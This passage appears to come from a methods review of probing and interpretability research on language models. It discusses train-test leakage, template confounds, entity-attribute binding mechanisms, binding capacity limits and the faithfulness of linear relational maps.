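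The leak had a much larger effect in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of hallucination detection. Its dataset contains several questions about each scientist. When the same scientists could appear in training and test data, the AUROC of an MLP probe rose from 0.765 to 0.904 for a Llama model, from 0.681 to 0.867 for a Mistral model and from 0.713 to 0.863 for a Qwen model. The AUROC of a second detection method on the same questions rose by only 0.009 to 0.026, so the leak's effect depends on both the classifier and the data. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the train-test split changed the AUROC of error-detecting probes by at most 0.003 in five models.

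Shared text can also push a score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset with two versions of each example, one where the context conflicts with the original answer and one where it doesn't. A random split often puts one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe is then tested on a near-copy of a training example with the opposite label, and it tends to predict the label it learned. At layer 8, its accuracy was 0.244 with a random split and 0.56 when both versions of each example were kept in the same split. A researcher who used the random-split scores to choose a layer could have rejected one that carries the information.

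*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects both kinds of error in its own first version. One probe scored single replies, and 74 percent of its test replies had their preferred or rejected partner in training. It was right 21.75 percent of the time, but above chance when the data were split by pair. The original split had caused the below-chance score, which the first version published as a key finding. A second probe scored the difference $\Delta$ between two replies' activations, and the data included both $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$, with opposite labels. This probe was built so that $f(-\Delta) = -f(\Delta)$, so once it had fitted one row it was certain to get the mirrored row right, and the split inflated its score.

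### Description texts in the slot study

Bogdan and Lindsey split their data by prompt, but their 10,000 prompts contain 80,000 character descriptions taken from a pool. The descriptions refer to every character as "they", so any description can go with any name. The paper doesn't give the size of the pool or mention dividing it between training and test prompts.

The same texts probably appeared in both the training and test prompts. If the pool held 100 texts for each of the 15 traits, each text would occur about 53 times, and nearly every text in the test prompts would also be in the training prompts. Even if each text occurred only twice, about 80 percent of the texts in the test prompts would have a copy in the training prompts.

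If so, the probe could have learned to associate the text about raindrops and smooth stones with "calm", whether or not the model had inferred that the character was calm. The number of different texts would then limit the evidence more than the number of prompts, because thousands of prompts built from 1,500 texts still contain only 1,500 descriptions of a character.

Reusing texts would weaken the claim about what the slots contain more than the claim that there are two of them. Even with reuse, the probe needs information about the previous description to name the previous character's trait, and it reads that information along different directions from those for the current description. But the information might identify a text instead of a trait. The correlation of 0.34 between the arrangements of traits in the two slots would also be harder to interpret, because it could partly reflect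 which texts represented each trait. The interventions avoid this problem because they used only the short lists.

A simple test would be to write new descriptions for all 15 traits, build new prompts from them and apply the trained probe unchanged. If the probe still classifies the current character's trait almost perfectly, it relies on something that different descriptions of the same trait have in common. If its accuracy falls to around 6.7 percent, it relied on the specific texts of the original descriptions.

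### Why repetition, length and number of items move together

Suppose a prompt describes $k$ characters, states each one's trait $r$ times and uses $t$ tokens per statement. Its length is

$$L = k \times r \times t$$

Six sentences like "Alice is tall." take 24 tokens. Stating every trait twice either doubles the prompt to 48 tokens or, if the prompt stays at 24, leaves room for only three characters. Shorter sentences could make up the difference, but they would say less about each character. Changing $r$ therefore changes at least one of the other three quantities.

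Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, tried to separate these quantities in an artificial language. Their documents contain 45 to 55 statements, each assigning a value to an entity's attribute. One value occurs up to $R$ times before a later statement replaces it, and the model has to report the current value. With average document length fixed, raising $R$ from 3 to 16 reduced the number of different entity-attribute pairs in a document from 27.6 to 8.7.

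They trained small transformers on these documents and measured how repetition affected the models' choice between the old and new values. The current value is always both the latest and the rarest, so they edited test documents to make the old value the rarest and counted how often this moved the model towards the old value. In the first of three training runs, the share was 0.66 for $R = 8$ and 1.00 for $R = 16$. The increase could be due to repetition or to the smaller number of pairs.

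Liao and Liang first shortened the documents with $R = 8$ until these had about as many pairs as the documents with $R = 16$. With $R$ unchanged, the share rose from 0.66, 0.45 and 0.76 in the three runs to 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98. The number of pairs seems to explain the rise, but the shorter length could too, since the documents went from 204 tokens to 116.

They then kept the length at 205 tokens and matched the number of pairs by changing how often the other values were replaced. The mean gap between $R = 8$ and $R = 16$ over three runs stayed at 0.28, but the median gap fell from 0.31 to almost nothing, because one run behaved very differently from the other two. The distance between copies of the old value still differed by 36 percent. Together, the two attempts rule out some simple explanations, but they don't show whether length, spacing or the number of pairs matters most.

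These experiments trained models and used no probes, but the arithmetic applies to any template. The condition missing from Wang's study has the same problem, because a block with three copies of the noun and 27 other words would match the length of 30 copies but contain up to 28 different words instead of one. Several imperfect comparisons that each let a different quantity vary are more informative than one presented as a clean test.

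### Choosing the split

To prevent leaks, researchers can identify what the similar rows have in common and keep all of those rows on one side of the split:

| What recurs | What to keep on one side |
|---|---|
| Activations or questions from one prompt | The whole prompt |
| Two versions of an example, or mirrored rows | The pair |
| Questions about one person or fact | Everything about that person or fact |
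| Description texts used in many prompts | Each text, wherever it occurs |
| Sentence patterns | Each pattern, with some held out for testing |

Researchers have to split reused description texts into training and test sets before building the prompts. Each prompt in the slot study contains eight descriptions, so grouping finished prompts that share a text would link nearly all of them into one group and leave nothing to test on. Splitting the texts first, separately for each trait, avoids this.

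*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* recommends counting the units that appear on both sides of the split. The count should be zero. The same grouping applies to margins of error. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because several answers to one question aren't independent evidence.

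Grouping identical texts still leaves near-copies. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), which classified purchases by their descriptions and used no probes, ungrouped splits overstated the accuracy of word-based classifiers by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points. Even after grouping, similar descriptions and shared brand names appeared on both sides of the split. Descriptions written by one language model may also share phrases, so a probing study should check for near-copies as well as exact ones.

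No train-test split removes repetition inside a prompt, because each prompt goes entirely into one set. Researchers have to vary the number of mentions independently of the label when they write the prompts. They can then train the probe on prompts with, say, one or three mentions and test it on prompts with ten.

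## How many entities and attributes a prompt contains

Three counts describe how much a prompt asks a model to keep apart: the number of entities $n$, the number of attributes per entity $m$, and the number of sentences $s$ that describe each attribute. Together they make up the prompt's attribute density, and they determine how many descriptive sentences it needs:

$$S = n \times m \times s$$

Bogdan and Lindsey's main prompts have eight characters with one trait each and four sentences per trait, for a total of 32 sentences. Their short lists have six characters with one sentence each. Many studies use one set of counts throughout. This is risky because a probe may predict one trait from another when there are few traits, and because a model may distinguish two items by a method that fails for twenty.

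### Traits that rule one another out

Suppose every prompt describes Alice and then Bob, and the researcher makes one of them tall and the other funny, varying which is which. A probe at the full stop of Bob's sentence can then predict Alice's trait every time by detecting only Bob's. The researcher would conclude that this activation carries both characters' traits, although it may carry only Bob's. Held-out prompts built the same way don't expose the mistake.

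With $k$ traits, Bob's trait rules out one option for Alice, so the best guess is right with probability $1/(k-1)$ instead of $1/k$:

| Traits in the list | Chance | Best guess from Bob's trait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 7.1% |

A linear probe can exploit this because it only has to lower the score of the trait that the activation marks as Bob's. The leak gets smaller with a longer list of traits and larger with more characters. If there are $k$ traits and the probe can read those of $j$ other characters, its best guess is right with probability $1/(k-j)$. With 15 traits, this probability is 8.3 percent for $j = 3$ and 12.5 percent for $j = 7$.

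Bogdan and Lindsey don't state whether two characters in a prompt can share a trait. A probe that read the current character's trait perfectly and guessed the rest would score 27.8 percent if they can't and 27.4 percent if they can. Adding a second slot raised accuracy by 17 points, so this 0.4-point difference can't explain the prior-entity slot. Whether traits can repeat matters more for the weak signals from characters further back, where the right baseline may be above 8 percent instead of 6.7.

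Dividing traits among the characters in this way also affects steering vectors. An average over prompts in which the previous character is tall would exclude every prompt in which the current character is tall. With 20 traits, if the two characters' traits make additive contributions to the activation, the vector for "the previous character is tall" would include −1/19 times the vector for "the current character is tall".

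Drawing each trait independently from the full list removes the leak, because Bob's trait then carries no information about Alice's. But eight independent draws from 15 traits produce a repeat in about 90 percent of prompts, and a question like "who is the calm one?" may then have several answers. A researcher can draw traits independently for the probing prompts and keep them distinct in the prompts that ask questions. If both sets of prompts need distinct traits, the baseline should be $1/(k-j)$.

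### Binding IDs

Removing the leak leaves the question of how a model links each entity to its own attribute, which researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the account that later studies build on. A typical prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model adds a tag, the binding ID, to the activations of each pair. If $e$ is the name in pair $k$ and $a$ is the country, the activations at the two words are

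$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ depends only on the word and $b$ only on the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the matching tag.

In tests on LLaMA-30B, the prompts paired two people with two countries. Replacing the activation at the first country with one from another prompt made the model link the first person to the new country, but didn't affect the other pair. Changing the position that the attention calculation assigns to the activations barely changed the answers, so the model wasn't matching names to countries by word position.

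In the strongest test, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the two countries' tags. They estimated the difference between the second tag and the first by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Swapping the names' tags as well brought it back to at least 97 percent, as expected if only the match between a name's tag and a country's tag matters. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

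The tags also transferred between templates. In prompts with three pairs, where chance accuracy is 33 percent, tags estimated from the same template gave 88 percent accuracy. Tags from a template that lists all the names before all the countries gave 87 percent, and tags from sentences about fruit gave 80 percent.

In one task that didn't fit, the prompt listed two answer options before a film review, for example C for "Negative" and A for "Positive", and the model had to answer with a letter. LLaMA-30B couldn't do this, so Feng and Steinhardt used tulu-13b. They made a second prompt with the letters swapped and copied activations from it, but only at the end of each option word and the space after it. The option words and their order are the same in both prompts, so the tags should be the same, and copying them should change nothing. Instead it switched the answers almost completely. The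 model had apparently stored the letter itself with the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. A researcher who searched these prompts only for tags could wrongly conclude that the model hadn't linked the letters to the options.

### From three pairs to twenty

When a prompt lists only two or three pairs, a tag that identifies a pair is hard to distinguish from a record of the pair's position. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for a record of position using prompts that place seven objects in lettered boxes, for example coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, they found a direction along which activations are ordered by the box's position in the list. When they moved Box Z's activation one step along this direction, the model answered that Box Z contained the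 stone. Further steps produced later items, although some steps repeated an item or skipped one. The tag therefore seems to include the pair's position.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues extended the list to 20 groups. Their paired prompts about Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim, described earlier, separate what they call the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. To answer "What does Tim love?", the model can use the place of Tim's group in the list (positional), the name Tim (lexical), or a pointer directly to "tea" (reflexive).

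The reflexive mechanism is the least intuitive, but it is useful because tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", which comes later, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name whose activation encodes tea. But the activation at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can follow. The intervention results were consistent with this explanation, since the model relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group and more on the lexical one when it came last.

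The paired prompts can't distinguish copying a pointer to "pie" from copying the answer "pie" itself, because both would produce the same output. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the answer in the second prompt with "cod", which doesn't occur in the first. If the copied activation contained the answer, the model should output "cod". It didn't when they copied the activation from the earlier of two adjacent layers, but it did when they copied it from the later one. The activation at the earlier layer seems to hold a pointer, which fails when the first prompt has nothing for it to point to.

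Position explains about 20 percent of the model's answers in the middle of a long list. For every list length from 3 to 20, position explained the answers well at both ends, but it explained those in the middle less and less well as the list grew. When the model didn't choose the group at the position the intervention pointed to, it often chose one nearby.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also trained linear probes to read a group's position in prompts with 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. The first and last groups were easy to identify, but those in the middle overlapped, and the overlap increased with the number of groups. A probing study with five groups could therefore report a clean code for position that would look blurred with twenty, even with the same model and wording.

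Their combined model turns this into a formula. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score for the answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$, whose width depends on the position. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group. This formula, with weights fitted to 70 percent of the combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ and tested on others, produced the earlier-mentioned similarity of 0.95 to Gemma-2-2B's output probabilities. Replacing the bell curve with a single peak lowered the similarity to 0.85, and removing the positional term lowered it to about 0.67.

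Fits to another task and another model gave values between 0.92 and 0.95. These figures describe averages over 150 interventions for each combination, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate. Every item in a prompt was also distinct. If two people loved pie, the word "pie" would no longer identify a single group, and the weights might change.

Lists with more groups are also longer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether length alone explained the results. They padded the shorter lists with sentences that mention no entities, such as "this is a known fact", until they were as long as the lists of 20 groups. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of groups mattered more than length over this range.

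They then added much more filler, up to 500 tokens between groups. The mixture of mechanisms changed little at first, even when the prompt was ten times as long. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened, and position was almost unusable in the first half of the list, except for the first group. A mechanism identified in a compact list may therefore not be the one the model uses when the same facts are spread over many pages. The pattern did not change when they varied the wording by choosing one of 12 phrasings at random for each group.

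### More than one attribute per entity

When each person has only one attribute, finding the person is enough to answer the question. If Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, the model also has to find the right fact about Jose.

Feng and Steinhardt also tried sentences with three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", and the tags still worked. But in each test they kept one part the same for everyone. If Carol and Samuel both come from Italy, the country doesn't distinguish them, so the model again only has to match names to hobbies.

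In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) gave each entity several attributes and labelled each attribute with two numbers, one for its entity and one for its relation. In "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", Phoenix would be entity 1, relation 1 and Perm would be entity 1, relation 2. They fitted a linear model that predicts both numbers from the activation at the attribute. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, a few directions in layer 15 predicted the numbers almost perfectly. A plot of the two strongest directions showed a grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

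The model also used the grid. Dai and colleagues moved the activation of an attribute like "Berlin" around the plane while asking the model where Jose lives. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the activation lay in Berlin's cell, and fell as it moved away. Disturbing the activations along these directions lowered accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

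A prompt with one attribute per entity has only one column of this grid, so a study that used only such prompts would have found a line and could have described binding as a single ordering. The grid is also ambiguous because the relations appear in a controlled order, so "relation 2" may mean "lives in" or "the second place mentioned for this person". Dai and colleagues used several templates and paraphrases to make position a less reliable cue. Shuffling the order of the relations separately for each person would test more directly which meaning is right.

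In the slot study, the slots also varied with how characters were grouped into turns. The additional slot for earlier characters described by the same speaker appeared only in the conversations, where the user and the assistant took turns. When the user described all eight characters in one turn, only the current-entity and prior-entity slots had clear roles. Bogdan and Lindsey say that the clean slot structure breaks down when a turn describes several entities, but they give no figure for the size of this effect.

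With four slots, the probe scored 56.3 percent on the single-turn prompts and 56.4 percent on the conversations. It could decode similar amounts of trait information from both layouts, but the information was arranged differently. A researcher who compared only the overall scores would have missed this difference.

The conversations had both one character per turn and two alternating speakers, so we can't tell which feature produced the additional slot. Prompts in which each speaker describes two characters per turn would help separate these. The number of sentences per character is also untested. Every character in the main prompts gets four, so the previous character is always described within the last few sentences. Giving one character two sentences and the next ten could show whether the prior-entity slot tracks the previous character or fades with distance.

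### How many pairs a model can recall

A prompt can also contain more entities and attributes than the model can handle. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured this limit in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, using lists of nouns and action words like those in the study of correct bindings behind wrong answers. They increased the number of pairs, $K$, and recorded the smallest $K$ at which recall fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's score for a single pair.

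Among 29 open models, this threshold ranged from 3 to 24 pairs, and 24 was the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models with older training recipes and 16 for those with newer ones. Larger models didn't always have higher thresholds. Five Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters had thresholds of 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4. In a second set of measurements on models up to 3 billion parameters, the load at which recall fell halfway to chance grew roughly as the 0.82 power of model size. The age of the recipe had no detectable effect in this set after controlling for size, but only three of the 11 models had newer recipes.

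The choice of baseline matters for reading these thresholds. Ravulapalli and Chadha set chance at 4 percent, for guessing among all 25 action words. A model that remembered which words were in the prompt, but not which noun each went with, would score $1/K$. That is 100 percent for one pair, so the midpoint would be

$$\frac{1 + 0.04}{2} = 0.52$$

and the model would fall below it at $K = 1/0.52 \approx 1.9$. A threshold of 3 is thus not far above what a model could achieve with no binding at all.

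The same baseline applies to probes. An accuracy of 60 percent is only slightly better than guessing when the prompt contains two pairs, but far better when it contains eight. Comparing raw accuracy across prompts with different numbers of pairs can therefore make a representation seem to weaken when only the chance of guessing correctly has dropped.

These thresholds also affect how to interpret a failure to find binding. If a Pythia model can't answer questions about eight characters, failing to find binding in a probing study with eight characters wouldn't show that the model can't bind two. Poor recall also doesn't prove that the information is missing. With eight pairs, Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe often recovered the correct word from trials that the model got wrong. Researchers can first measure recall at several densities, then probe on both sides of the point where it falls.

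### Variety in the training data

The number of different words in a model's training data can determine whether it learns to bind entities to attributes at all. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". In place of these words, they used arbitrary tokens with new pairings each time, so a model couldn't memorize the answers.

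The test for binding IDs used averaged activations to swap the tags and measured how often the model switched to the other attribute. This flip rate was 23 percent with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100 percent with the larger vocabularies. A network with no attention also reached 100 percent, so binding IDs don't depend on the transformer's design.

They also varied how many tokens had a fixed role in training, appearing only as entities or only as attributes. The flip rate fell from 100 percent when no token had a fixed role to 44 percent when all of them did. This drop is harder to interpret because they measured flip rates in these experiments on prompts that reversed the roles. A model that had only ever seen "Alice" as an entity might fail to answer when "Alice" was the attribute, and that would count as a missing flip even if the model used tags on ordinary prompts.

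Accuracy didn't always show which method a model had learned. In a related task, models had to continue a pattern such as ABA or ABB with new tokens. Models with a vocabulary of 100 generalised to new examples, but their flip rate was only 5 percent. Training them on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate to 95 percent. Models with small vocabularies also developed the more abstract method if training continued long after they had become accurate.

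Here the variety is in the model's training data, so it produces a real difference between models. This difference becomes a template confound when a researcher trains a toy model on one narrow template, finds no binding IDs and concludes that such networks don't form them. For a pretrained model, adding more names to the probing prompts can improve the test but can't change which method the model has learned.

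### Boxes and stories

Much of the evidence about which models can track entities comes from one dense template. In Kim and Schuster's task, a prompt lists what each box contains ("Box 0 contains the painting, Box 1 contains the bell" and so on), then describes objects being moved between boxes. Studies using this task found reliable tracking only in models with billions of parameters and extensive training on code.

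Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, replaced the boxes with short stories. In one, Emma tidies her room, puts a wallet in a bag and then moves it to a box. Each story contains one to four objects. They tested the smaller models by comparing the probabilities of two continuations, only one of which matched the object's location. Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion, and it reached human level at 410 million. People given a similar two-way choice scored 79.3 percent.

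This doesn't show that natural wording made the difference. The stories also come from templates, and they contain at most four objects, while Dai and colleagues' 2024 version of the box task has seven. The question also changed, from what a box contains to where an object is. The answer format changed too, and it seems to matter a great deal, since models without instruction training did no better than chance on the same kind of story when they had to produce the location themselves.

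Some of the two-way choices may also be too easy. In the paper's simplest example, Dora puts a photo in a bag. The correct continuation has her take it from the bag and put it in a drawer, and the wrong one has her take it from the drawer and put it in a box. The story mentions only the bag, so a model that favours words it has already seen would choose correctly without tracking anything. In an example with three objects, the wrong continuation takes a pen from a basket that the story never mentions. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words and found almost no change in accuracy, but they did not change the places in that control.

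On the two-way choice, human accuracy fell as the stories got denser, from 89 percent for the simplest stories to 76 percent for those with three objects. How recently the story had mentioned the object didn't explain the drop. Each step in difficulty changed some mixture of objects, places and movements, so the results don't show which of these made the stories harder.

A researcher could test the effect of wording by describing the same seven objects and movements once using numbered boxes and once as a story. Both versions would need the same question and the same answer format, and the wrong answers should name only places the text has already mentioned.

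## Which relations and questions the researcher selects

When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced boxes with stories, they changed the question as well as the wording. The choice of question can affect a result as much as the wording or the number of items. Relational selection is the researcher's choice of which relations or questions to test, and which answers they allow. A relation links a subject to an object, as "has the capital" links France to Paris. No study can test every relation, so a claim like "language models encode relations linearly" always generalises from a sample. Researchers pick relations that have clear answers and ready-made data, rather than sampling at random. In the slot study, the question determined whether the model *used* a trait, but it can also determine whether a property looks decodable.

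### One linear map per relation

Give a model the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" and it continues with "trumpet". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a simple calculation could replace the many layers of processing in between. Let $s$ be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" at an intermediate layer, and $o$ the final activation, from which the model produces "trumpet". A linear relational embedding approximates one from the other:

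$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

The table of weights $W$ and the constant vector $b$ belong to the relation "plays the instrument" and are the same for every musician. For each of eight subjects, Hernandez and colleagues computed how much a small change in each number of $s$ changes each number of $o$. This table of sensitivities is called the Jacobian. They averaged the eight Jacobians to get $W$, rather than training it on labelled examples as they would a probe. The factor $\beta$ makes up for the average's tendency to understate the changes.

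They judged each map by its faithfulness, the share of subjects for which it gives the same top token as the full model:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{top}(\beta W s_i + b) = \mathrm{top}(o_i)\}$$

Hernandez and colleagues judged a map faithful when its prediction matched the first token of the model's own answer, and they tested only subjects for which that answer was correct. They also ran the maps backwards to work out how to change the subject representation $s$ so that the model would say "guitar". These edits tended to succeed for the relations with faithful maps, which is evidence that the model uses the information.

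### How the sample decides the conclusion

Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 relations: 26 factual, 8 commonsense, 6 linguistic and 7 about social biases. In GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, the linear maps were more than 60 percent faithful for almost half of the relations. No linear method they tried exceeded 6 percent faithfulness for a company's CEO, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The wording of the prompt made much less difference than the relation. Faithfulness ranged from 84 to 87 percent across four prompts asking for a country's capital, and from 41 to 46 percent across three prompts asking for a person's occupation.

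Hernandez and colleagues drew the careful conclusion that models encode some relations linearly and others not, but their figure of "almost half" describes the relations on their list and would change with a different list. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) fitted the same kind of map to a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, for the 28 relations on that list whose subjects are named entities. Faithfulness was 87.5 percent for a country's capital and 7.5 percent for a person's father.

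Their results for single relations show how much the choice of relations can change the conclusion. The average over all 28 is about 66 percent. A researcher interested in geography might have tested only the language, capital and largest city of a country, the country of a city, and the country and continent of a landmark. Those six average 90 percent. With the same model and method, the six least faithful relations, which include fathers, mothers, CEOs and the arch-enemies of superheroes, average 20 percent.

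Some of the individual figures are also rough. The dataset has only 24 countries for the capital relation, so 87.5 percent is 21 of them. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ for each relation using the same subjects they scored, which probably raises all the figures a little.

### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

A linear map works for "capital of" but not for "father of". Rohweder and colleagues suggest that this difference depends on whether the subject alone already makes the answer prominent, rather than on whether the relation is linear. To test this, they built the entity lens, a readout that never receives the relation.

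For France, the lens starts from the prompt "France is known for". It takes the activation $s_e$ at "France", subtracts the activation $s_i$ of another country, and multiplies the difference by that country's Jacobian $J_i$. Then it averages over several such reference countries:

$$\mathrm{CEL}(e) = \mathrm{mean}_i\,[J_i(s_e - s_i)]$$

The subtraction removes what the countries have in common, so the result should favour words that the model connects with France in particular. The lens ranks every token in the vocabulary this way. Rohweder and colleagues then looked up the rank of the answer that the model gives when someone does ask about the relation, such as "Paris" for the capital. The table converts their median scores back into approximate ranks:

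| Relation | Faithfulness of the map | Typical rank of the answer in the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 88% | 7 |
| Person's native language | 92% | 49 |
| Landmark's continent | 92% | 270 |
| Person's university | 59% | 24,000 |
| Person's father | 7% | 5,100 |
| Company's CEO | 5% | 32,000 |

Across the 28 relations, the lens score and faithfulness had a rank correlation of $\rho = 0.7355$, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

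Rohweder and colleagues checked three other explanations. A relation in which many subjects share an answer might be easy for any method, so they counted the subjects per answer, which ranged from 1 to 189. Removing the effect of this count raised $\rho$ slightly, to 0.757. Common words might also be easy to predict, so they estimated the probability the model assigns to each answer token after generic openings. Removing the effect of this probability gave a $\rho$ of 0.755. Finally, 11 of the 28 relations are about people, so they left out each type of subject in turn, and $\rho$ stayed between 0.696 and 0.799.

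The control for common answers is the weakest because it removed only the effect of the answer token's probability, which had almost no correlation with faithfulness. The number of training documents that mention an answer had a correlation of 0.57 with faithfulness, so it remains a possible explanation.

The size of the correlation also depends on the model and the prompt. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.74 across seven models, and in three of them a simpler readout that applies no Jacobian did better. For Qwen3 8B, the correlation was only 0.34 with the original prompt, 0.66 with a line break added before it, and 0.73 with "Entity:" added before it. The line break had a technical rationale, since activations at the first position of a prompt can be abnormally large. Still, the readout depended on its template even though it was designed to be independent of the relation.

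Two relations can strongly affect a result in a sample of 28. At first, the maps for presidents' birth years and election years scored 100 percent for faithfulness. Rohweder and colleagues then found that OLMo's tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3". The model and the map had both predicted the space, and the scoring counted this as agreement. When they moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 74 and 79 percent. Without this correction, the correlation over all 28 relations would have been 0.416.

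### Fifty-four answers of "University"

The relation between people and their universities has a similar problem. For 54 of the 91 people in the dataset, the model's first token is "University". A map that ignored the person and always produced "University" would therefore have a faithfulness of

$$\frac{54}{91} \approx 59\%$$

The fitted map also scored 59 percent. It may have learned only the word "University", or it may have missed some of those 54 people and got others right. Both explanations fit the score, which doesn't show in either case that the map can distinguish Oxford from Yale.

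The control for shared answers counts full names, so it misses different answers that begin with the same token. The 91 people attended 69 different universities, an average of 1.3 people per university, so by this count the relation is almost as varied as the one between people and their fathers. But 29 of the 69 names begin with "University". Counting first tokens would match what faithfulness measures.

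A constant answer can explain the score for one relation without explaining the average. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared linear maps with this baseline on 28 relations from the same dataset, using four models. Always giving the most common token matched the model's output about 20 percent of the time, while the maps matched it 53 to 56 percent of the time. Reporting the baseline next to each relation's score would show which relations account for the maps' higher average.

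Small answer sets also inflate faithfulness scores. The map from a first name to a gender was 53 percent faithful, compared with 7 percent for fathers, but guessing between two genders would be right about half the time.

In the extreme case, the model gives nearly the same answer to everything. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, propose a score that detects this. Let $p_i$ be the model's probabilities for the allowed answers to question $i$, and let $H$ measure how spread out they are, from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even spread. The score is

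$$\mathrm{CSS} = 1 - H(\mathrm{mean}_i\,p_i) + \mathrm{mean}_i\,H(p_i)$$

If a model is certain that every sentence is an opinion, both $H$ terms are 0 and the score is 1. If it is certain that half the sentences are opinions and half are facts, its average answer is split evenly between the two, the first $H$ is 1, and the score is 0. When Valer and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B to tell facts from opinions, it scored 0.91. A linear map can fit answers that vary this little with its constant alone, so its success would be almost no evidence about the model's activations.

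### Maps that extract a property

A map fitted to one relation may also work for others, but researchers can find this out only if their sample includes related relations. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and scored the results against the true object instead of the model's own answer. The map for "city in country" should fail on people's names if it is specific to that relation, but if it extracts "the country associated with this", it should also predict where a person with a given name was probably born.

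On the original 47 relations, most maps worked best on their own relation, and few worked well on others. But those relations have little in common, so the results could suggest that each relation has its own map even if some maps captured a broader property. Christ and colleagues therefore built a set of 79 relations with deliberate overlaps, including several about countries, colours, genders and opposites.

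The maps now formed groups. The maps for a landmark's country and a country's main language worked on each other's subjects, as did those for the opposites of nouns and adjectives. Scores were zero between groups with no property in common. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were interchangeable, scoring around 65 percent. The occupation map scored higher than the trait map on traits. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract coarse properties and don't capture specific relations.

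The gender results are the least convincing because there are only two answers, so a map that always gave the more common one would transfer just as well. The country results are better evidence, since a constant answer would rarely be right for both sets of subjects. Constant answers are still a concern overall. When Christ and colleagues compressed all the maps into one small model and tested it on new subjects, it was right 42 percent of the time on average, while always guessing the most common object was right 30 percent of the time.

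The groups didn't always match what the researchers had expected. The relations they had chosen for "age" had nothing in common, and "gender" split into one group for roles and another for people's names. So a researcher can't tell from the names of two relations whether the same map works for both, and has to test it.

The choice of relations also determined whether the compressed model could produce maps for relations absent from its training data. On the general set, it succeeded only for relations so close to a training relation that the two maps were nearly interchangeable. On arithmetic relations like "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", it was right 96 percent of the time. These relations lie close together and differ in a regular way, so this success does not predict how the model would perform on relations such as "father of".

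### The same relations in new words

A property extractor could still depend on the sentence around the subject. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained linear probes to classify the relation between two words as same meaning, opposite meaning, more general, more specific, or none. They put each word pair into three sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", and used different words in the training and test pairs.

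They then gave the same probes for Llama 3.1 8B two formats that had not occurred in training. Chance is 20 percent:

| Format | Best layer | Average over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | 84% | 72% |
| "A occurs with B" | 92% | 47% |
| "A B" | 74% | 55% |

Peak accuracy mostly holds up under the new wording, which is good evidence that the probes don't simply recognise the training sentences. Diera and Scherp conclude that the information is still there but the probes are less well tuned to it. However, peak accuracy is inflated because it comes from the best of 32 layers, chosen on the test data. Average accuracy fell by 25 points for the new sentence, so a researcher who had fixed the layer in advance might have seen a large drop.

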